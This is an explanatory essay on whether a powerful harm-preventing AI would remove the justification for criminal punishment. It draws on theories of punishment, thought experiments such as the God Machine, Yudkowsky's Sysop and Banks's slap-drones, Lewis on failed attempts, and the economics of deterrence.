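# Would a Powerful AI That Prevents Harm Remove the Need for Punishment?

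## What is the worry, and what is punishment for?

Punishment is a burden that someone deliberately imposes on a person for a wrong the person has supposedly done, usually with some expression of blame. States punish through the criminal law, with fines, unpaid community work, prison and in some countries death. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* starts from the point that punishment needs a justification, because ordinarily nobody may lock people up or take their money. A very common justification is that punishment stops people from harming one another. But something else might stop the harm with less suffering, and some people think a sufficiently capable artificial intelligence could do that. If it did, would there still be any point in punishing?

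### The argument

A short version of the argument appeared in 2023 in the comments under Kyrtin Atreides's *the ethical basilisk thought experiment* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good. Atreides held that any AI with sound ethics would reward and punish people in proportion to their responsibility for what they had done. If medicine can extend life indefinitely, Atreides wrote, several thousand wealthy investors will spend "the next few billion years" being punished for their crimes.

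Arturo Macias, an economist and risk manager at Spain's central bank, replied that such an AI would have no reason to punish anyone. The past is fixed, so hurting a wrongdoer now cannot undo the wrong. Punishment benefits humans by improving later behaviour, but it causes suffering now. A being far more powerful than humans could instead improve behaviour by controlling people or even altering them. "Punishment is a crude mechanism useful for social interaction among near peers," Macias wrote. In roughly the same way, an adult minding a toddler puts the scissors on a high shelf rather than announcing a penalty for touching them.

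Macias also argues from the economics of crime. A would-be offender's expected punishment is the probability of conviction multiplied by the severity of the sentence. If courts convict one burglar in ten and the sentence is ten months, the expected punishment is one month. If better policing raises the conviction rate to one in two, courts can cut the sentence to two months and keep the expected punishment the same. Macias thinks the whole history of penal justice follows this pattern.

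Taken alone, though, this reasoning only supports smaller punishments. An authority that caught every burglar would still have to do something to them. That would be perfect enforcement, in which people can still commit offences, but the authorities detect and sanction every one. The remark about near peers goes further, because it supposes an AI that stops the burglary. A preventive AI is one that can stop most or all serious harm by people before they do it. Nobody has built one, and the question is what would follow if one existed.

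Macias was writing about punishment *by* the AI. Getting from there to the courts and prisons that humans run takes one more step: if the AI keeps people from harming each other, then people don't need to punish each other either. Laid out in order, the argument goes like this:

1. The harm that punishment prevents is the only thing that justifies it.
2. Punishing people is therefore wrong wherever some less burdensome method would prevent the same harm.
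3. A preventive AI would prevent that harm at a lower cost.
4. So once a preventive AI exists, nothing justifies punishment.

Most of this is much older than AI. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, wrote in 1789 that "all punishment in itself is evil" and could be excused only if it promised to exclude some greater evil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) explains that for consequentialists, who judge practices by their results, the benefits of punishment must outweigh its costs, and no gentler method that would do the same job can be available. The costs are considerable, and they fall on the people punished, their families and taxpayers. Sociologists add that heavy use of prison can weaken a community's informal ways of keeping order. Some critics, such as the British social scientist Barbara Wootton in the 1960s, argued that gentler and more effective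 methods already existed. The AI version of the argument replaces those methods with an imaginary one that works far better.

The conclusion depends heavily on the words "the only thing" in the first line. Someone who thinks punishment does another kind of good can accept that an AI would prevent all the harm and still think punishment would be justified. Atreides answered Macias in roughly this way. On Atreides's view, the purpose of ethics is to measure the value of what people have done and respond accordingly, not to change behaviour, so a system that measured a wrong and then let it go would not be ethical. The two disagreed about what punishment is for, and they could have had most of that disagreement without mentioning AI.

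### What "undermine" might mean

The claim that AI would undermine punishment is really several claims, and they don't stand or fall together.

Removing the need for punishment might mean that there would be fewer occasions to punish. If nobody manages to commit murder, the courts have no murderers to sentence. The penal system could stay as it is and still be justified, though it would rarely be used. A village where nobody has stolen anything for ten years can still have a good law against theft, and that law may be the reason nobody steals.

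Or it might mean that punishment would lose its justification, as the numbered argument concludes. This could happen even if there were just as many people to punish. Suppose the preventive AI begins operating on a Monday. The prisons hold the same people as they did on Sunday, all of them guilty of real crimes. If prevention was the only justification for keeping them there, and the AI now handles prevention, someone has to explain why they should not all be released.

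The remaining possibility is that punishment supplies good things that would disappear along with it. The Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria suggested something like this in 1764, when he wrote that without punishments the despotic spirit in every person would drag society's laws back into chaos (quoted in Thomsen 2022, *What is punishment?*). *H.L.A. Hart and the Justification of Punishment* (1992) describes a similar belief as widespread today, namely that people will not respect laws unless those who break them suffer for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions more modest possible benefits, such as reassuring people who are afraid of crime and satisfying people who want to see wrongdoers suffer and might otherwise take revenge themselves.

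Fewer occasions to punish could be very good news, and so could the end of any need to justify punishment. Anyone who agrees with Bentham that punishment is an evil should be pleased to get rid of it. Macias seems to agree. A few months before the exchange with Atreides, Macias (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence as exit strategy from the age of acute existential risk*, called a superhuman intelligence the definitive governance tool, partly because it would not share the sectional interests of human groups. The only plain worry is the loss of good things, and that is a worry only if punishment really supplies them and nothing else could.

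### What counts as punishment

The philosopher Thomsen credits the classical definition of punishment to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who drew on earlier work by Antony Flew. In Hart's standard case, punishment involves pain or something else that people normally find unpleasant, and it falls on an actual or supposed offender for an offence against legal rules. Human beings other than the offender administer it intentionally, with the authority of the legal system whose rules the offender broke. Some later writers add that punishment must also convey censure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes this in its shorter account, which describes legal punishment as something the authorities intend to be both burdensome and condemnatory. Philosophers tend to class a parking ticket as a penalty rather than a punishment, because it burdens the driver without really condemning anybody.

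Thomsen finds Hart's mention of human beings strange, since the Klingons and Vulcans of *Star Trek* could surely punish someone. The punisher must act intentionally, but a separate rule about species adds nothing useful. If that is right, an AI capable of intentions could punish people too, as Atreides expected it to. The worry about preventive AI is that it would leave judges with nothing worth doing, rather than that it would replace them.

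Several other things resemble punishment. Suppose a man sets out to burn down his neighbour's barn. If the neighbour has locked away the petrol, or an AI disables the man's lighter, that is prevention, and it stops the fire from starting without anyone having to blame him. If the neighbour catches him with a lit match and wrestles him to the ground, that is defence, which has to end when the attack does. A prison sentence typically begins long after the particular attack is over, though some philosophers have tried to justify punishment as a kind of self-defence by society as a whole.

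Suppose instead that the authorities confine the man because he is dangerous. That is closer to quarantine, where a person carrying an infectious disease may have to stay in isolation solely because of the danger, without having done anything wrong. Nino, in *A consensual theory of punishment*, asks how far the same grounds could make punishment legitimate. Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso, who doubt that people have the sort of free will that blame requires, would go further and treat dangerous offenders on the model of quarantine. It is not obvious whether this would replace punishment or just be punishment under another name.

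Now suppose the barn burns down and the man has to pay for it. Whether this is compensation or punishment depends on what the payment is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* compares a criminal fine of £1,000 with civil damages of £1,000. The damages serve their purpose as long as the victim gets the money, even if the payer is too rich to notice or an insurance company pays. A fine fails if an insurance company pays it, because the court wanted the offender to feel it. Damages also depend on how large the loss was, whereas a fine typically depends on how culpable the offender was, so a reckless act draws a larger fine than a careless one. If the court sends the man to prison for six months *because* he burned down the barn, that is punishment by any definition.

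These distinctions are useful, but they can't show by themselves whether a practice is justified. Hart warned against the "definitional stop", the trick of settling a moral question by choosing a convenient meaning for a word. If an AI locked people in their homes for a month whenever it predicted that they would become violent, its owners could truthfully say that it had never punished anyone, but those people would still be owed a justification.

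### What punishment is for

Three of the usual purposes of punishment are ways of reducing crime. One is deterrence, which means discouraging wrongdoing by threatening to punish it. For example, someone thinking about robbing a shop might decide against it for fear of prison. Deterrence can work on people who have never been tried for a crime.

Incapacitation makes a particular person unable to offend. A burglar in a cell can't break into houses, even if he still wants to. This purpose of punishment is the closest to what a preventive AI would do, except that prison incapacitates people after a conviction and the AI would incapacitate everyone in advance. Some theorists deny that incapacitation is a properly punitive aim.

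Reform changes offenders so that they no longer want to offend or are better able to resist. The philosophers Herbert Morris and Jean Hampton proposed a moral version of this, in which punishment teaches offenders that what they did was wrong. Both thought the lesson benefits offenders as well as the people they might otherwise have hurt.

Retributivists hold that wrongdoers deserve punishment, and that this helps to justify punishing them whether or not it reduces crime. They disagree about why wrongdoers deserve it. Some say that a criminal gains an unfair advantage over everyone who accepts the law's restraints, and that punishment removes this advantage. Others say that a criminal owes the victim a moral debt, which returning stolen money does not settle.

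Communicative theories justify punishment as censure, a message of condemnation. Theorists disagree about whether the message is mainly for the wrongdoer, the victim or the public. They also have to explain why it should take the form of prison, when a guilty verdict read out in court already condemns the act.

Lastly, punishment may help to uphold shared rules. Crimes can damage the trust that people need to live together, and some theorists value punishment because it supports cooperation under stable public institutions. This overlaps with deterrence but isn't quite the same, because a shopkeeper who has never been tempted to steal may still care whether the rule against stealing is upheld.

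A person can believe in several of these purposes at once, and Hart showed how to do it without contradiction. In an essay of 1959 he argued that the question of what justifies punishment runs together at least two questions that deserve separate answers. One is about the general aim: why have a system of punishment at all? The other, which Hart called the question of distribution, is about who may be punished. (How much to punish them is a further question again.)

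Hart agreed with Bentham about the general aim of punishment. Gardner (2008), in *H.L.A. Hart's Punishment and Responsibility*, explains that Hart measured the benefit of the system by the wrongs it prevents. Hart always counted the suffering of the person punished as a harm, however guilty that person was. His answer on distribution sounds much more like a retributivist's. He held that only people who have broken the law may be punished for breaking it, and that punishing an innocent person is unjust even if it would prevent a lot of crime.

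Lecture notes from Pomona College discuss an example Hart used to show that this second principle is independent of the first. Under Nazi rule it could be a crime to help a sick person of the wrong race. Nobody deserved to suffer for breaking such a law, but punishing people who had *not* broken it would have been a further injustice. Hart thought the principle mattered because it gives people a fair chance to avoid punishment by choosing to obey the law, which a society that values individual freedom should want.

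This matters for the argument about AI because "wrongdoers deserve it" could answer either of Hart's questions. For Hart, guilt limits whom the state may punish but does not give it a reason to punish them. If an AI prevented all future wrongs, a follower of Hart would still believe that only the guilty may be punished, but would have no reason left to punish anyone. A retributivist who thinks the *aim* of the system is to give the guilty what they deserve could accept the same limit and still have a reason to punish, so the two could disagree about whether to keep prisons.

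Gardner points out that it is a bit misleading to sort the purposes of punishment into those that look forward and those that look back. Retributivists also think that punishing will bring about something good, namely that the guilty suffer as they deserve, and Hart disagrees with them about whether that is good at all. For the argument about AI, it is better to sort the purposes by whether the good that punishment brings consists in avoiding future harm.

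| Purpose | The good that punishment should bring | Does it depend on preventing future harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | People who might offend hold back | Yes |
| Incapacitation | This offender cannot offend again | Yes |
| Reform | This offender no longer wants to offend, or resists better | Mostly, though some also count the moral lesson as good for the offender |
| Desert | The wrongdoer bears a burden that fits the wrong | No |
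| Censure | The wrongdoer, the victim and the public hear that the act was wrong | No, though censure may also discourage crime |
| Upholding shared rules | People keep trusting the rules and one another | Partly, since trust and cooperation have value beyond the harm they prevent |

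## How could an AI prevent harm, and what would be left to punish?

An AI could step in before someone decides to do harm. It could also wait until the person reaches for a weapon, the attack begins, or the attack is over and the victim needs a doctor. The later it steps in, the more the person will have done that others might want to punish. So whether a preventive AI would leave courts with nothing to punish depends a lot on when it steps in.

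Suppose Colin runs a small building firm with Ruth, his oldest friend. On Monday he finds out that she has been secretly arranging to push him out. Ruth has broken no law. If nobody interferes, Colin will stab her on Thursday evening.

### Changing the decision

The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined an AI called the God Machine, which would stop Colin very early. They don't propose building it, and Persson and Savulescu (2016) say in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* that it is unlikely to exist in the foreseeable future, if ever. They use it to examine whether there is any good reason for the dislike most people feel when they hear about it.

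The God Machine monitors all the mental states of every human being and can alter them within nanoseconds without the person noticing. It rarely intervenes, but when it detects that someone is about to decide to commit murder, or has just decided to, it makes the person change their mind or forget the idea. Persson and Savulescu add that the machine might also stop people from killing unintentionally, but they treat this as optional.

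The machine acts only against gravely immoral behaviour, such as murder, torture and rape, and leaves people free to commit petty theft and tax evasion. Persson and Savulescu set this limit because they think any interference with freedom is bad in itself and can be justified only by preventing something worse. (The philosopher John Harris thinks the machine would destroy far more freedom than they admit.) Persson and Savulescu also think the case for blocking a borderline type of act would get stronger if people began to commit it very often.

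With the God Machine running, Colin lies awake on Tuesday night and begins leaning towards killing Ruth. Before he decides to, he finds himself thinking about breakfast. On Thursday he goes to work in a bad mood.

A court would have nothing to try Colin for. Even if the machine intervened a few nanoseconds after he decided to kill, he would not have acted on the decision, and he may not even remember what he was thinking about. The American law professor Michael Rich explains in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* that the law traditionally requires a guilty act before it holds anyone liable for an attempt. The act is the evidence that the person really wanted to commit the crime.

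Savulescu and Persson wrote in an earlier article, quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, that nobody is free to commit serious crimes even now, because the law forbids them. They said the machine would only make such crimes impossible. In 2016 they granted that this goes further than any law, since people can break a law if they are willing to risk the punishment.

Much wrongdoing would still occur, however. Colin could still slash Ruth's tyres or forge a few invoices. Persson and Savulescu don't say whether the machine would prevent burglary, large frauds and pub fights, and criminal courts spend much of their time on offences like these. Careless killing would also continue unless someone switched on the optional extra. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message never decided to hurt anyone, so there would be no decision for the machine to change.

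### Removing the option

An AI could instead leave Colin's mind alone and change what he is able to do. Rich calls a government measure of this kind an impossibility structure, which he defines as government action aimed at making forbidden conduct effectively impossible for individuals. Governments ordinarily fight crime by telling people that they "shouldn't" do something, whereas an impossibility structure means that they "can't" do it.

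Rich gives three features that set these measures apart. First, the government must be behind them. A law requiring bars on every window would be an impossibility structure, but a homeowner's own decision to install bars is not. Second, the measure must stop the act rather than ensure that the person is caught. A device that brakes a car as it approaches a red light qualifies, while a camera that photographs every car running the light is ordinary deterrence. Third, the measure applies to everybody, without a court first finding that they are dangerous. A rule that all new cars must have an ignition interlock, which tests the driver's breath before the engine will start, is an impossibility structure. If a judge orders a convicted drunk driver to install one, that is ordinary crime control.

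In *Punitive and preventive justice in an era of profiling, smart prediction*, the legal scholars Deryck Beyleveld and Roger Brownsword use a broader term, "technological management", which they define as using technology to manage people's practical options, by designing products, places or people or by automating a process. The design may force or prevent an action that might otherwise only be subject to a rule. It may also remove people from the activity, as a driverless train does. One of their examples is a supermarket trolley whose wheels lock when a customer tries to take it out of bounds.

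Their definition doesn't mention governments or crimes, but it does mention the design of *persons*, which might cover something like the God Machine. Rich also discusses drugs that would weaken antisocial desires. So the distinction between changing a decision and removing an option is a bit unclear.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, imagined an AI that removes harmful options across the solar system. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes a "Sysop Scenario" in which a superintelligent AI acts as the operating system for all the matter between here and Neptune. Yudkowsky calls this Sysop "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself." It does whatever people ask unless the request breaks the rules that protect everyone else. It would refuse, for instance, to kill somebody or to give one person more than a fair share of resources.

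Yudkowsky imagines only one such AI because he worries that if there were many independent AIs, one of them would eventually be an aggressor. Another might use unbreakable defences to shelter a community whose rulers torture people. He presents the scenario as his personal opinion about what a benevolent superintelligence would probably choose, not as something for its programmers to decide.

The Sysop would work much like an impossibility structure, although it would not be a government in the usual sense. Yudkowsky gives the example of a man who hates interference. He can do anything he likes with the matter he controls, but if he tries to turn it into a laser aimed at your house, he gets an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky concedes that this sounds like a child's fantasy, and offers it only to show that an all-powerful system need not be meddlesome. The Sysop protects your house without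 altering the man's mind, but he has still tried to burn the house down.

How much Colin has done before he is blocked depends on how early he is stopped. Rich points out that the databases that track people's purchases could also stop them from buying the ingredients of explosives. If a system like that refuses to sell Colin a knife on Wednesday, he has only tried to buy one. Suppose instead that every knife blade retracts when its point gets close to someone's skin. Colin walks into Ruth's office on Thursday and stabs at her chest, but only the handle hits her. She has a bruise, but he has done everything in his power to kill her.

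Colin might also get past the system. Rich expects that some people will evade any impossibility structure by luck, skill or determination, and that the devices will sometimes fail, so he thinks the conduct has to remain a crime even where technology blocks it. People may also switch to another method or another crime, which criminologists call displacement. Colin could pick up a brick instead, or set fire to Ruth's garage. Social scientists disagree about how much displacement happens. A law about knives would leave quite a lot of room for it, but the Sysop would leave none because it would control the brick and the matches too.

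### Stopping the act

Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels about the Culture describe a civilisation without laws, where people live in great comfort alongside powerful AIs. In *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks explains that a murderer there is offered treatment and assigned a "slap-drone", a machine that follows the murderer for life to prevent another murder. People who are violent but haven't killed anyone get something milder. *why culture wins* (2018), an essay on Banks's work, uses the slap-drone to illustrate how technology might make criminal justice unnecessary, since there may be no need for courts and prisons if drones can supervise individuals at all times.

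The slap-drone doesn't quite show this, because it arrives after the first murder. It is a form of incapacitation, like prison but much less confining. It also looks rather like a punishment for the murder, and Banks introduces it with the words "punishment, if you will".

Slap-drones also don't explain why the Culture has so little crime in the first place. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* recounts how the hero of the novel *The Player of Games* (1988) tries to explain his society to an outsider. He says that everybody carries a terminal, so it is difficult to get away with anything, and that there are very few motives left for crime anyway. Banks likewise writes in his notes that there is little reason to steal in a society where nothing material is scarce.

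Somebody would have to assign a slap-drone to every person in advance for the drones to work as a preventive AI. Colin could still buy a knife, hide it in his briefcase, walk into Ruth's office and swing it at her, but his drone would catch his wrist an inch from her ribs. Ruth would be unhurt, but she would have seen the knife coming, and Colin would appear to have committed attempted murder.

### Repairing the harm

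Finally, an AI might let a stabbing happen and then repair the harm. This isn't strictly prevention, but a good enough repair could leave the victim no worse off than prevention would. Websites already do something similar when they delete pirated material after somebody has posted it. Rich mentions another legal scholar, Christina Mulligan, who lists "perfect correction" alongside "perfect prevention" and "perfect surveillance" as kinds of perfect enforcement.

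Medicine in the Culture goes much further. People there can switch off pain and recover fully from wounds that would kill an ordinary human. Banks therefore defines murder as *irretrievable* brain-death. If Ruth's heart stopped on Thursday and doctors had her back at work on Friday, Colin would not have murdered her by that definition.

Colin would still have planned the attack, bought the knife and stabbed Ruth. A perfect repair would settle the question of compensation, because Ruth would have her health back. But the AI would have provided it, and Colin would have given up nothing. A judge who thought that stabbers deserve prison would have little reason to change her mind because of the repair. Ruth would also remember being stabbed. The AI could delete the memory, but doing that without her consent would wrong her again.

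### Why punish people who fail?

Unless the AI steps in very early, it mostly turns successful crimes into failed ones. Courts already punish failed crimes, and their reasons for doing so bear on whether punishment would still be needed.

In his 1989 paper *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, the American philosopher David Lewis described two men, Dee and Dum. Each shoots at his enemy, hoping to kill him. Dee kills his and Dum misses. Dee faces execution, or whatever the maximum penalty is, for murder, while Dum gets a short prison sentence for attempted murder.

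Lewis finds that the usual reasons for punishing people apply equally to both men. If the wicked deserve to suffer, Dum was just as wicked as Dee. If the public wants to express its abhorrence of wicked and dangerous conduct, Dum's conduct is as good an example as Dee's. Deterring murder means deterring attempts, because nobody makes a separate choice about whether to succeed. And Dum has shown that he is willing to shoot at people, so everyone else may be safer with him in prison. These are good reasons to punish failed attempts, but they don't explain why courts should punish them less severely than successful ones.

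The Pomona College class notes *Philosophy of Law Fall 2019* (2019) record two objections that students raised to Lewis. One was that a threat to punish only successful crimes could still deter attempts, since everyone who attempts a crime means to succeed. Lewis discusses a similar idea, that a failed crime needs no punishment because the criminal gained nothing from it. He replies that such a minimal system would probably deter only the most calculating criminals, and that punishment has purposes besides deterrence. If a preventive AI stopped every crime from succeeding, the students' proposal would mean that nobody was punished, and a would-be killer who knew this would have no punishment to fear for trying.

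The other objection was that success often shows how committed the criminal was. Lewis agrees that courts should punish a wholehearted attempt more severely than a halfhearted one. But success is poor evidence of wholeheartedness, because a careless shot may hit while a careful killer is thwarted. Lewis compares relying on success to giving older criminals longer sentences on the theory that older people tend to try harder.

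Some philosophers think Dee may simply be guiltier than Dum because of his luck. Thomas Nagel calls this "moral luck", but Lewis thinks that mostly just names the puzzle. He finds moral luck easier to understand when two people would both give in to a temptation and only one of them meets it, because they end up as different people who have done different things. By contrast, whether a bullet hits or misses makes no difference to what the person who fired it is like.

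Lewis then offers his own rationale, based on a penal lottery, in which the punishment is a *risk* of something terrible. For example, armies used to punish a mutinous regiment by putting one soldier in ten to death. In Lewis's version, everyone convicted of attempted murder draws a straw, and those who draw a short one die. The odds match the risk that the criminal imposed on the victim, so someone who gave the victim an 80% chance of dying draws from eight short straws and two long ones.

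Lewis changes this lottery one step at a time and claims that no step makes it less just. An official could draw the straws before the trial. The winners could go to prison briefly, so that people take the trial seriously even when they know the defendant has drawn a long straw. Instead of drawing straws, the official could re-enact the crime with a stand-in victim, and the criminal would lose if the stand-in died. The crime itself is already a perfect copy, so the criminal could lose if the real victim dies. That is the existing practice, in which Dee dies and Dum goes to prison.

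So perhaps courts punish Dee and Dum equally after all, by exposing each of them to the same risk. Lewis thinks this explains the practice better than the alternatives do, but he doesn't call it just: "Most likely it isn't, but I don't understand why not."

Lewis was writing about attempts that fail by luck. If a drone is *certain* to catch Colin's wrist, his attempt fails by design and Ruth is never in danger. Several of the reasons for punishing Dum are much weaker in Colin's case. Keeping Colin in prison makes nobody safer if he can't hurt anyone outside it, and there are no murders left to deter. It may still be true that he is wicked and deserves to suffer for it, or that somebody ought to condemn what he did.

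The lottery leads to a similar result. If the odds are supposed to match the risk to Ruth, which was zero, every straw in the bundle is long, and Colin would get only the short prison sentence. Lewis points out that "risk" can mean several things, including the objective chance that the victim dies and the chance as the criminal saw it. In a world where everyone has a drone, Colin would surely have heard of them. But if he hadn't, he would have thought he was very likely to kill Ruth, and by the second measure most of his straws should be short.

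### When everyone knows the attempt will fail

When Rich asked who should pay for impossibility structures, he considered charging their cost to the people who attempt the crimes these structures prevent. In legal terms, someone whom a structure stops has made a completed attempt. But Rich argues that once people know about the structure, a failed attempt no longer shows that they wanted to break the law.

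A woman has had two glasses of wine and isn't sure whether she is over the limit for driving. Today, if she doesn't want to break the law, she takes a taxi, because she might otherwise drive drunk. Once no car will start for a drunk driver, she can press the start button to find out, and take a taxi if the car doesn't start. The man in the next car is very drunk and intends to drive home. He presses his button and his car doesn't start either, so anyone watching would see the two of them do the same thing.

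This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes courts could keep punishing attempts much as before. It is worst for offences like drunk driving and speeding, where the legal limit is hard to judge and innocent people often come close to it. They would come even closer if they knew the car would stop them from exceeding it.

The argument is weaker for a stabbing, at least at first. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to swing a knife at a colleague's ribs, and Colin hid his in a briefcase. But in a town where nobody had been stabbed for fifty years, people might lunge at their friends with knives as a joke, or at their enemies as a rude gesture. If Colin was completely sure that the drone would catch his wrist, he can hardly have been trying to kill Ruth. Perhaps he wanted to frighten her, which would be a lesser wrong.

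An effort to defeat the safeguard would be better evidence of a guilty purpose. If Colin had spent Wednesday learning how to jam the drone, nobody could think that he was relying on it. The main serious crime left might then be tampering with the AI. Rich mentions, in discussing a different problem, that a legislature could make it an offence in itself to get round an impossibility structure. He worries that this would detach the law from its moral basis, since people would be guilty of evading a machine rather than of doing what the machine was there to prevent. The worry seems small in Colin's case, because he would have jammed the drone to kill someone. It would be more reasonable if someone disabled a speed limiter to get an injured child to hospital.

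### Wrongs that are not harms

The trouble between Colin and Ruth started with a betrayal, which many people would find harder to forgive than a punch. Yet none of these AIs would have prevented it. What Ruth did wasn't grave enough to trigger the God Machine. She used no weapon, so a knife or a drone would have had nothing to stop. The Sysop would let her do as she liked within its rules, which seem to be mainly about things like killing, coercion and taking other people's resources.

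An AI might count betrayal as a harm, since Yudkowsky's short summary of what a friendly AI should achieve includes eliminating involuntary pain, and Colin's pain was involuntary. But to prevent it, the AI would have to control what friends may hide from each other and whom they may stop liking, which would be hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's emphasis on respecting each individual's will.

Other wrongs cause no pain. Suppose Ruth promised her dying father that she would look after his letters, and burned them the day after the funeral. He will never know, and nobody else wanted them. Many people would say that she wronged him, though someone who thinks that only harm matters might say that nothing bad has happened. In his article, Lewis similarly says that Dum violated his enemy's right not to be endangered, even though the bullet missed.

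Free riding means enjoying the benefits of a shared arrangement without doing one's part. An electrician who hides £3,000 of income from the tax office does no noticeable harm to anyone, because losing the tax on £3,000 doesn't close a hospital. If every electrician and plumber did the same, a hospital might close. An AI that checked each act separately for serious harm would never find any in such cases. Persson and Savulescu put tax evasion among the lesser wrongs that people could still commit and learn from under the God Machine. The electrician is a more natural example than Colin for the view that criminals deserve punishment because they gain an unfair advantage over everyone who obeys the law.

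States punish tax evasion. They also punish some things that do hardly any harm, and Rich cites a catalogue of American offences that includes colouring rabbits and failing to return library books. They mostly leave people to deal with betrayals and broken promises in other ways, apart from ordering compensation when somebody breaks a contract. In the Culture, according to Banks, nobody will speak to a person with bad manners, the party invitations stop, and sarcastic anonymous articles about them start to appear. These are punishments too, even though no court imposes them.

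## Would the threat of punishment still be needed to deter crime?

If a preventive AI stopped every serious crime, nobody would need to threaten anyone with punishment. If it stopped nearly all of them, threats might still be needed, because people might keep trying. How large a threat would discourage them depends on how often they expect to succeed.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

The American economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, analysed crime policy as a set of choices about spending and sentences. A society decides how much to spend on police and courts, which affects an offender's chance of conviction. It also decides how large the punishments will be and what form they will take. The offender in this kind of model holds back if his expected punishment, which is the chance that the police catch him, p, multiplied by the penalty, S, is greater than his gain, G:

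pS > G

Suppose Leo wants to steal a bicycle that he can sell for £1,000. He thinks the police have a one in two chance of catching him, though only after he has spent the money. A penalty, such as a fine or a few weeks in prison, will put him off if he would pay more than £2,000 to avoid it.

Now suppose an AI blocks a share q of all thefts. Leo makes £1,000 only if his attempt gets through, so on average he expects (1 − q) × £1,000. If the police go after failed thieves as well as successful ones, his expected penalty is the same as before. The threat then works whenever

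pS > (1 − q)G

| Share of attempts the AI blocks | What Leo expects to make from an attempt | Penalty that will put him off |
|---|---|---|
| None | £1,000 | More than £2,000 |
| 90% | £100 | More than £200 |
| 99% | £10 | More than £20 |

So with a good enough AI, the penalty for stealing a bicycle could be very small. The AI would probably see who Leo was when it stopped him, and if that made conviction certain, a penalty of just over £10 would be enough to deter him. Even that might not be needed, since stealing a bicycle takes some effort. If Leo would rather pay £15 than make that effort, he will stay at home once the AI blocks 99% of thefts, even if there is no penalty.

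The penalty needed to deter a crime rises with the criminal's potential gain. If a thief could sell a stolen painting for £1 million and the AI blocks 99% of attempts, each attempt is still worth £10,000 on average, so with a 50% chance of conviction the penalty has to exceed £20,000. The same reasoning applies to non-financial gains, such as that from killing a rival, as long as the killer would give up the gain to avoid a long enough sentence. Some killers wouldn't, so no threat of punishment deters them.

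The table assumes that Leo knows how good the AI is. If he has never heard of it, or thinks he can outwit it, he still expects to make £1,000, and only a penalty above £2,000 will discourage him. Without one, he would still attempt the theft, although the AI would probably stop him.

The table also assumes that courts punish failure. Steven Shavell (1990), in *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts*, argues that the law has to punish harmless attempts as well as harmful ones if the expected penalty is to exceed the benefit. Suppose instead that courts punish only the thieves who get away with a bicycle. Then the AI cuts Leo's expected penalty by exactly as much as it cuts his expected gain:

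(1 − q)pS > (1 − q)G

The (1 − q) cancels out, leaving the same rule as in a world with no AI. Unless the effort alone put Leo off, the penalty for a successful theft would have to stay above £2,000 even if the AI blocked 99.9% of thefts. Rich thinks that a blocked attempt may no longer prove that anybody meant to break the law. If courts therefore can't convict people for blocked attempts, they may have to keep something like today's sentences for the few attempts that succeed.

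Where courts can convict people for attempted crimes, Shavell points out that punishing attempts is a fairly cheap way to raise the chance of a penalty, compared with trying to prosecute more of the people who do harm. It would cost even less if an AI had witnessed every attempt.

### When 99% is not enough

Suppose 100 burglars each make one attempt a year in a town, and they all succeed. The town then gets an AI that blocks 99% of attempts. There is only one burglary in the first year, so the authorities stop punishing burglars. If attempts then rise to 10,000 a year, 100 will succeed, as many as before the town had the AI. If attempts rise to 20,000, there will be twice as many burglaries as before.

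Attempts could rise a hundredfold without any new burglars, because someone who fails and faces no penalty can try again the next day. If the same 100 burglars each tried twice a week, they would make 10,400 attempts a year and succeed about 104 times.

If punishment is abolished, crime will rise above its level before the AI if attempts multiply by more than 1/(1 − q), where q is the share of attempts the AI blocks. An AI that blocks 90% of attempts can offset a tenfold increase, and one that blocks 99.9% can offset a thousandfold increase. Whether attempts would grow that much depends on the crime. Fraudulent emails cost almost nothing to send, so a single fraudster could easily make 10,000 attempts. Attempted murders would probably grow much less, because most people don't want to kill anybody.

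None of this justifies keeping punishments as severe as they are now. A small penalty for every attempt might have deterred most of the burglars from trying again. The authorities' mistake was to drop even that penalty while the AI still let some burglars through.

With a perfect AI, that mistake would be impossible. But perfect *prevention* differs from perfect *deterrence*, in which the threat of punishment is so convincing that nobody ever offends. The criminologist Daniel Nagin notes in *Deterrence* that when a threat succeeds there is no perpetrator to punish, so society avoids all the costs of imprisonment. A perfectly deterred town would therefore have empty prisons, as would a town with a perfect AI. If both towns closed their prisons and dismissed their judges, however, thefts would soon begin only in the town that had relied on deterrence.

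The case for replacing punishment with AI is weakest where deterrence works best, because a threat that nobody has to carry out causes very little suffering. But in practice the threat of punishment often fails to deter people, and many of them go to prison.

### How well do threats work?

In the model, doubling the chance of conviction deters Leo exactly as much as doubling the penalty. Actual offenders don't seem to respond this way. Nagin concludes from the research that the certainty of being caught deters people more effectively than the severity of the punishment. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary for policymakers from the research agency of the US Department of Justice, calls certainty "vastly more powerful". Tyler (2025) also ranks certainty first, then the speed of punishment, then its severity.

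Some of the best evidence on whether harsher penalties deter crime comes from studies of young people who become old enough for adult court. In Florida, offenders move at 18 from juvenile courts to adult ones, where the penalties are much harsher. If harsher penalties deterred them, offending should drop suddenly at that age. Nagin reports that David Lee and Justin McCrary looked for such a drop in individual crime histories and found one so small that it could easily have been chance. Randi Hjalmarsson used a national survey to check whether young Americans knew the penalties had changed. On reaching adulthood, young men put their chance of going to jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher than before, but there was no convincing sign that they committed fewer crimes.

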